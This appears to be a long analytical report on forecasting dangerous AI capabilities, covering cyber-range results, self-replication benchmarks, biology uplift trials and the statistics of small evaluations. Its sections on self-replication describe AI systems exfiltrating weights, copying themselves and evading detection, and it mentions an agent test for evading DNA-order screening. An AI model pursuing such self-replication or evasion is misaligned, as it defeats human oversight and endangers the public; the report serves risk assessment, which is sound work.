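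The software around a model can do some of the work for it, for example by keeping track of a plan or making specialised tools available. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found success rates of 20 to 40 percent in scenarios where agents attack and defend at the same time, and results varied by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the software suited the model. Reflection acknowledged that better software could raise Beam's scores materially, but doubted that this explained the unsolved scenarios. A capability can therefore appear without new training when somebody writes the missing piece as an ordinary program.

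People can fill gaps too, but they don't always manage it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by RAND, a research organisation, that looked for uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with an AI model than without one. Participants generally struggled even with AI assistance, almost none succeeded at the harder challenges, and any uplift was too small to be statistically significant. According to the paper, by April 2026 agents had made offensive abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. It seems that novices working with a model in the earlier study still lacked something that later agents could provide.

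Whether a person can make up for a subskill the model lacks depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity concerns attacks without human intervention, so a person can't supply the missing skill. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to people with a basic technical education, who have some skills of their own. A model could meet a threshold like Anthropic's while still being poor at several subskills, if its users already had those skills.

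### More than one route

The product and minimum rules describe a single route to a goal. An attacker can usually choose among several routes and needs only one to work. With five independent routes that each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The first route to open also sets the date, whereas with necessary subskills the last one to arrive does. If a forecaster expects five routes to open on the same date, again with errors of 12 months, the earliest will open about 14 months before it on average, so a forecast based on one route, however carefully analysed, will tend to be late.

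AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, suggests how hard it is to list the routes in advance. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the agent to find, but the designers planted none in this one. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, with automated protection against malicious software. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the successes at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

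AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected the range to last much longer than it did, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. He gave no date, so nobody can measure the error in months. But these were specialists judging a composite capability on a network they had designed themselves, and they still underestimated the pace of progress.

Part of the explanation is how the agents worked. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. An agent that can make a tool it lacks depends less on any fixed list of subskills. A faulty router setting also let the agents skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete, so the task was somewhat easier than intended.

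The test was favourable to the agents in other ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections, and no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real ones. But AISI noted that bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved the agents' results.

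GPT-6 Astra did much worse when Irregular gave it challenges on current commercial software and hardware, again without planted flaws. It solved none in the most difficult group, and Irregular concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Because a model can defeat one well-defended target every time and never defeat another, it is hard to say when it acquired the ability to attack "well-defended" systems in general.

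### Self-replication

Researchers have tested the parts of autonomy far more often than the whole. One example is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without help. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, divides this ability into four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of storage, setting the model up on new computers, and staying in operation.

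*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) summarises the RepliBench results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. RepliBench scored each task separately and never joined the tasks into one chain.

An estimate of the whole from these parts depends heavily on how the forecaster treats repeated attempts. A pass@10 of 50 percent corresponds to a success rate of about 7 percent on a single attempt, if the attempts are independent. On a chain with one such task from each of the four areas, an agent would succeed about twice in 100,000 runs if it got one try at each task, and in 6 percent of runs if it got ten. The same test scores therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 3,000. To choose between them, a forecaster would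 need to know whether the agent can recognise a failed attempt and try again without being noticed.

Later work has moved towards testing the whole chain of skills. The 2026 study divides the capability into hacking and copying, which means transferring the model's weights, its prompts and the software that lets it act as an agent. It found that language models can do both autonomously. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes an intermediate approach, tracking simplified versions of self-replication and AI research separately from the skills that precede them.

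*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviewed two 2025 studies and found that they reached opposing conclusions. RepliBench, which used many separate tasks, suggested that models fell short of autonomous replication. The other study used fewer but more integrated scenarios and found weak evidence that models were approaching it. Neither showed a model replicating over a sustained period without human help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

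According to the review, there is a substantial gap between performing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. But both studies are older than the models that completed AISI's ranges, so the gap may have shrunk considerably since. More component tests would not show by how much, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already do most of the components at least some of the time.

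## Biology tests compared with work in a laboratory

Biological thresholds such as Anthropic's depend on what people can do with a model's help, so the relevant measure is how often those people succeed in a laboratory. Most biology tests instead measure how often a model answers questions correctly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers, mostly to examine how scores on such tests relate to real-world risk.

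A correct answer may not be enough to make an experiment work. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and much of what experienced biologists know is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. People also need materials and equipment, and an experiment may take weeks, while a model can answer a test question in minutes. Someone using a model also has to ask useful questions and notice when an answer is wrong, which is especially hard for a beginner.

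Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving models to one group of people and not to another. If p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without them, they can report the difference p₁ − p₀, the risk ratio p₁/p₀, or the odds ratio, which is [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀/(1 − p₀)]. The risk ratio and odds ratio are almost equal when success is rare, but they can differ greatly when it is common. If success rises from 5 to 10 percent, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.1. If it rises from 45 to 90 percent, the risk ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 11.

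### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks.

Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks where they could use models and tasks where they had only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

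Novices with models had 4.16 times the controls' odds of answering correctly, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent for the controls and just over 17 percent for the novices with models, who therefore gave about three and a half times as many correct answers.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without. Experts without models scored 22 percent, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

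Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent. The novices outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, by 28 percent to 21. But this exception may not mean much, because a few participants had found questions from that set online.

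One long virology task showed no uplift: novices with models scored 53 percent on average, and those without scored 58 percent. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suggested that this left participants with a reading task instead of a search for information. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding information faster, which would matter less to someone who already had the right paper. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

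The novices were also overconfident. When those who had used models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A wrong answer means one missed item on a test, but in a laboratory it could waste days of work and scarce materials.

### Novices working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial that measured physical laboratory work. The researchers ran it at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

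Participants worked alone, without protocols or technical instruction. The model group could use the latest systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned the groups. The five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers used harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

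The researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
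| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of the model group and 63 percent of the internet group completed the cell culture task, a significant difference.

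Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 steps, all except the final step of cloning. If the steps were independent and models had no effect, the model group would lead at 21 or more steps about once in 180,000 trials.

But the steps were far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over. If each of the four tasks counts as one comparison, the model group would have a 1 in 16 chance of leading in all four even if models made no difference. Even that overstates the evidence, because the same people attempted all four tasks. The researchers' statistical analysis put the probability that models helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

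### Low uplift, low power or hidden progress

Models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices in the trial to complete the core tasks within eight weeks. The success rate with models was 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 13 percent.

The models' effect on the chance of success is much less certain. The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both a large reduction in completions and a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have meant a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that rise.

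The trial was too small for this purpose because the researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned it assuming completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have been enough.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. This analysis used more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

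The completion rate may also have hidden real progress. An advantage in choosing an approach or starting the work would not affect that rate if most people then failed at a later stage. With more time, some of the people who were ahead might have finished.

The cloning results give reason to doubt that more time would have been enough. In the model group, 22 people reached the task's intermediate milestone, but only 12 of them finished the task. In the internet group, 18 reached the milestone and 14 of them finished. These numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, but they show that an early lead does not always last. In cell culture, however, the model group was still ahead at the end.

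Most plausibly, the models gave modest help with individual tasks, and the trial was too small to show how this affected completion of the whole sequence. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift, and the lead at 21 steps is equally weak evidence that these novices were close to succeeding.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photograph of their cells or equipment. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in words.

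The models also often gave wrong advice. In the cloning task, they frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The model group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models, also found frequent errors, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

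Forecasts depend on why the novices failed. If the main cause was wrong advice, their success could rise quickly as models improve, and testers could follow much of the change by grading answers. Better answers might have little effect if the main cause was a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so one barrier is now lower. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed to the failures, because the same participants faced both.

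The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they could not ask other people for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined group might work for much longer.

### What each study implied for a forecast

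A forecaster who had seen only the computer-based study could reasonably have concluded that models had reached a threshold like Anthropic's, or soon would. Novices with models had outscored experts on several tests, and the models could do even better by themselves. In the laboratory, however, the completion rate was 5.2 percent with models and 6.6 percent without them. If the study's odds ratio of 4.16 had also applied there, the rate with models would have been about 23 percent.

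The laboratory trial alone provides little basis for estimating when models will reach the threshold, because a single trial gives no rate of change. It also doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate, which some people would already consider significant help. A forecaster who had only this trial might nonetheless have concluded that the threshold was still far away.

The difference between the two results is probably real. If novices without models get 5 percent of answers right, the interval for the odds ratio in the computer-based study corresponds to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3. The interval for a typical laboratory task was 0.74 to 2.62, so the two ranges barely overlap. The models were from the same generation, so most of the difference probably came from the tasks and the people.

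Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial. These forecasts were nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the actual rate for the model group. The gain they predicted, 15 percentage points, is well outside the trial's interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points, but the ratio they predicted, 2.25, is inside the interval for the risk ratio.

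Much of the error therefore came from misjudging how difficult the work was even without AI. The researchers misjudged this too, expecting 58.5 percent of the internet group and 85.5 percent of the model group to succeed at cloning, when the actual rates were 18 and 16 percent. A forecaster who knows how good a model is can still be badly wrong about uplift, because uplift also depends on how capable the model's users are.

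These forecasters expected too much, whereas AISI's specialists expected their hardest cyber range to last longer than it did. Moving every predicted date in the same direction can't correct both errors.

The dates on which developers apply safeguards don't show when uplift became significant, either. In 2025, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could give meaningful help, according to the product's system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has the same designation, so measuring progress by designation would show no change between the two.

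### How testers assess the models of 2026

Both uplift studies used models from 2025, and scores on biology questions have risen considerably since then. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of the model with its biological filters off scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. In 2025, the novices had scored 28 percent with help from models.

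GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and improved modestly on questions about human pathogens, but it did worse on two other question sets. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological capability. Even a steady rise in scores would be weak evidence about what novices can do, since the best model of 2025 had already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the virology test.

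These scores also exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they don't measure the help available to an ordinary user. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review and got refusals from nearly every model. In the 2025 study, by contrast, about 90 percent of participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. These experiences aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that uplift can change when safeguards do, even if the model's ability stays the same.

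SecureBio now also tests agents on longer tasks. In one evaluation, an agent has to reproduce a published biological AI tool from scientific papers, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched or exceeded the published results in some cases. Another measures whether an agent can evade the screening that companies use to detect dangerous DNA orders. Virologists also question the model themselves. These tests are closer to real work than isolated questions are, but the assessment did not include people working in a laboratory.

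Other new tests use the kind of evidence laboratories produce. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI said it created them because older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for publication, which may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

Interpreting results and deciding what to do next appear to be quite different skills. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. In each task, an agent receives the information that scientists had when they made a decision and has to choose the next step. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria.

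The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could often supply such a hint, while a novice might not know that one was needed. The same model could therefore give an expert much more uplift than a novice, and its score without hints would not measure this difference. Agreement with the laboratory's choice is an imperfect measure because more than one next step may be reasonable.

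#### Biology in the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biological evaluations into tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold, and tests that are only for information. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that performance fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved the Critical designation in biology, but was not confident that it didn't.

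Some recent system cards have a narrower range of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model designed for biology, lists eight biological evaluations for its safety assessment, consisting of questions and prediction tasks.

In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes at length from the card's account of several less familiar tests. One, Bio-Probe, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. The test is small, though, and it does not measure whether the model can help someone obtain such a result.

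Another test, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can develop new methods for computational biology. OpenAI grades the accuracy and novelty of each method separately. It sees open-ended creativity as a possible route to threats that are hard to anticipate. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science tried to elicit ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts in creative or novel ways.

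A simulation by Sequitur Research is the closest of these tests to laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The task required the model to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Nobody guided it once a run had started.

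The simulation covers planning over a long period, which question-and-answer tests omit. But it replaces manual skill with instruments that the model can operate, and it assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility. It is therefore better evidence about automating a good laboratory than about helping a novice with few resources. The ability to automate laboratory work could matter more if automated laboratories became widely available, because users would need less skill of their own.

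A simulation can also be easier than real work if it leaves out some of the ways experiments fail. To find out how well simulated scores predict real success, researchers would have to compare them with results from physical laboratories. OpenAI has not yet set a score on this test that would indicate concerning uplift, so forecasters could try to extrapolate scores but would not know which one to watch for.

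## Conclusions drawn from few test items

Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer items than large general benchmarks, which have hundreds or thousands. Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results, LabBench has 20 tasks, and each of AISI's cyber ranges is a single network. Results from so few items leave forecasters unsure how capable today's models are, and even less sure how fast models are improving.

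### Why the tests are small

Hard items are expensive because experts have to write and check them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 legal contracts that cost about $2 million to label. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, a set of about 300 advanced problems, and some of its 23 categories still have fewer than three problems.

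Many testers also want human baselines, which record how long experts take on the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR usually had about four people attempt each of its 228 software tasks. At that rate, timing 100 eight-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one expert. METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

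This work is harder to share because a published task can end up in a model's training data, and a realistic task in biology or hacking could help an attacker. Some cyber tests are public, but they are also small. The two that national AI institutes used in a joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), have 40 and 79 tasks.

Running a model is cheap by comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full attempt at a cyber range by Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so testers can afford to run the same few items many times, and they often do.

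### What ten runs can show

The success rate in a few runs may be far from the true rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of runs. Testers who report this uncertainty usually calculate a 95 percent interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of successes and n is the number of runs. When Bowyer and colleagues tried this formula on simulated benchmarks with 100 items, its intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer items. After ten failures in ten runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed.

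For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies both formulas to some results like those from AISI's ranges.

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100–100% | 76–100% |

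If a developer had set a threshold at finishing half of all runs, neither three nor six successes in ten would show which side of it a model was on. Even 30 successes in 100 runs would leave a range of 22 to 40 percent. (The wider interval of 7 to 65 percent given earlier for three in ten comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious.)

When there are no successes, the upper limit is easy to calculate directly. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 26 percent. Ten failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of about one in four. The table's limit is slightly higher because it comes from an approximate two-sided interval.

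Comparisons between models are uncertain too. Mythos Preview's completions of The Last Ones rose from three to six with the newer checkpoint. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, that result implies about a 90 percent chance that the newer checkpoint was really better at this range. But the change in its true success rate could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 60, so a forecaster would know that the model had probably improved but almost nothing about how fast.

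### More runs or more items

These intervals only describe how often a model would succeed in further runs on the same network. Forecasters usually want to know how often it would succeed across a class of networks, and repeated runs on one network are a poor substitute for testing the model on others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a test has n items and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of its average score is

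[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n.

Here x is the model's true success rate on an item, so Var(x) measures how much that rate differs between items. E(σ²) is the average variance between runs of the same item. Running each item more times reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both.

Miller considers a case where the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Ten runs of one item then give a standard error of 32 points, while one run of each of ten items gives 16. Even unlimited runs of one item would leave a standard error of 29 points, the same as running three items once each.

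To compare models' individual cyber skills over time, AISI uses 70 tasks, only eight of them at expert level, and gives models five attempts at each. Treating the 40 expert-level attempts as independent would give a standard error of about 8 points for a score of 50 percent. If the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example, the correct standard error is 12 points.

Test items can also be related to one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. METR's 228 tasks likewise fall into 79 families.

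Small tests are better at comparing two models on the same items, because an unusually hard item lowers both scores. In another of Miller's examples, pairing the results reduces the variance of the difference in scores by a third. Pairing helps to show that a new model is better than an old one, but it helps less in showing whether either has reached a threshold, since an easy set of items would raise both scores.

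### AISI's estimates of task length

AISI can learn something about hard tasks from easier ones by fitting a curve to tasks of many lengths. Its suite of self-contained cyber tasks, which had 96 items in July 2026, covers skills such as attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

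From these figures, AISI calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability. METR developed the method for software tasks, using the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. AISI reports the horizon at 80 percent success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 percent. If β is 0.7, for example, a model that completes half of all two-hour tasks will complete 80 percent of 30-minute tasks. AISI estimated an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025.

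AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with up to 100 million on the cyber ranges. The cap makes results comparable over time, but it understates what models can do. AISI also needs the cap because, without it, the best models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the capped results probably understate the pace of progress as well.

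In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The table shows how much these differences change a forecast of when the horizon will rise from 16 minutes to eight hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
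|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 39 months |
| 5.0 months | 5.3-fold | 25 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 23 months |
| 4.1 months | 7.6-fold | 20 months |

The revision moved the forecast date by 16 months, while leaving out any one model moved it by no more than three. The trend therefore didn't depend on any single earlier model, but leaving out earlier models can't test whether later ones will follow it. The next two, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both substantially exceeded the trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

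Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, about seven months after the release of Sonnet 4.5. Under the forecasts in the table, that much progress would have taken at least 20 months. The comparison overstates the forecasts' error a little, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest model in cybersecurity at the time. The suite also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours.

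Suppose a model could reliably solve 80 percent of the eight-hour tasks that AISI might have chosen, and none of the rest. It would have a 26 percent chance of solving all six tasks in a test. A perfect score on six tasks is compatible with a success rate as low as about 61 percent. To rule out a rate below 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, AISI would need the model to solve 14 out of 14 tasks. The fitted curve does better by using results from shorter tasks, but only if success declines with task length in the way the formula assumes.

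The human times for these six tasks are also uncertain, since AISI has only a few baselines for them. If experts need half as long as AISI estimates, the models' horizons on long tasks are too high by one doubling, or 4.7 months of progress at the February rate. Errors confined to the longest tasks would distort both the dates and the doubling time, while an error by the same factor at every task length would change only the dates.

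AISI calculates error bands by repeatedly drawing tasks and runs at random from the ones it has. Bowyer and colleagues found that a simpler version of this procedure gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Redrawing the same six tasks also can't show how a model would do on a much harder seventh task.

### Models at the floor or the ceiling

A score of zero or 100 percent sets only an upper or lower limit, respectively, on a model's ability, so a forecaster can learn little from it about the shape of a trend.

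Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the ceiling of AISI's suite. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. The upper limits on both models' horizons were therefore very high. The suite measures these two models least precisely, although they are the most informative about whether progress has sped up.

Scores on Zero Energy went from floor to ceiling between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models. Repeating those runs would not let AISI estimate a rate of progress, because it would still have no model in between.

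Leaving out a few models can make a trend useless. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and a tester measures six models released three months apart, with each measured horizon typically off by a factor of 1.6. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from about 3 to 10 months. If the last three models are at the ceiling and the tester leaves them out, the interval from the remaining three includes zero growth. Leaving them out also biases the estimate, because a model is most likely to reach the ceiling when it is better than the trend predicted.

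Testers can write harder items, but models may saturate those quickly as well. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to be challenging for years were lasting only months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, slightly longer than one doubling time at its February estimate. More spending would reduce the errors that come from having few items, but only if the items are funded before the models arrive.

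### When weak tests agree

Several weak tests can together be strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some ability, then sees three positive results, each three times as likely if the model has the ability as if it does not. If the tests' errors are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27 and the probability becomes 75 percent. If all three tests have the same flaw, the second and third results add nothing, and the probability rises only to 25 percent.

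The evidence on cyber progress falls between these cases. AISI calculated from METR's results that, excluding Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 when it tested hacking skills with the help of ten security professionals. The estimates are based on different tasks and different human experts, so a few odd items are unlikely to explain why they are all so short.

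But all three also measure difficulty by human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found a problem with that measure. They reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

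If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid growth in AISI's estimates came from models crossing this easy stretch, and Lyptus's figure could have the same bias. But Nguyen and Fithian did not test cyber tasks, and they do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. Their result also can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on tasks of eight hours or more.

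Evidence that doesn't depend on human time is especially useful here. Mythos Preview's completions of AISI's cyber ranges are one example. In another, the security company Palo Alto Networks used AI models to scan more than 130 of its own products. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* reports that the company then published 26 vulnerability entries covering 75 issues, when it normally publishes fewer than five entries a month. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, but real software has few of the weaknesses of an artificial test, so this is good additional evidence that the models had improved a lot.

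Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much variety helps, using nearly 30,000 runs on nine general benchmarks for AI agents. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With the same total number of tasks, reliability rose from 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 when they spread the tasks over all nine. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks added to a single benchmark would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 in the cases they studied. The gain is limited because models' rankings depended on the agent software they ran with, and each benchmark had results from only two or three kinds.

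This supports using several different tests, and varying the software around the model, over making one test longer. But Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably tests rank models, and a set of tests can rank models correctly while making all of them look too capable, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the order unchanged. The Last Ones, Zero Energy and AISI's individual tasks all lacked active defenders. Their agreement is good evidence that newer models are better at hacking, but it can't show how close any of them is to beating an actively defended network.

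## All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

All-or-nothing scoring gives a model no credit for getting closer to success. A score can therefore jump from floor to ceiling, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy range, even if ability has risen only modestly.

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task is 1/(1 + e^(−4(θ − z))), where θ is the model's ability and z is the task's difficulty. This is the item response formula from earlier, with a slope of 4.

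| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 1.8% | 17% |
| −0.5 | 12% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| +0.5 | 88% | almost 100% |

If a forecaster expects a model's ability to equal a task's difficulty but could be off by up to half a unit in either direction, the success rate could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. The same error would change a benchmark average by only about 5 points if the test had many items with difficulties spread evenly over ten units.

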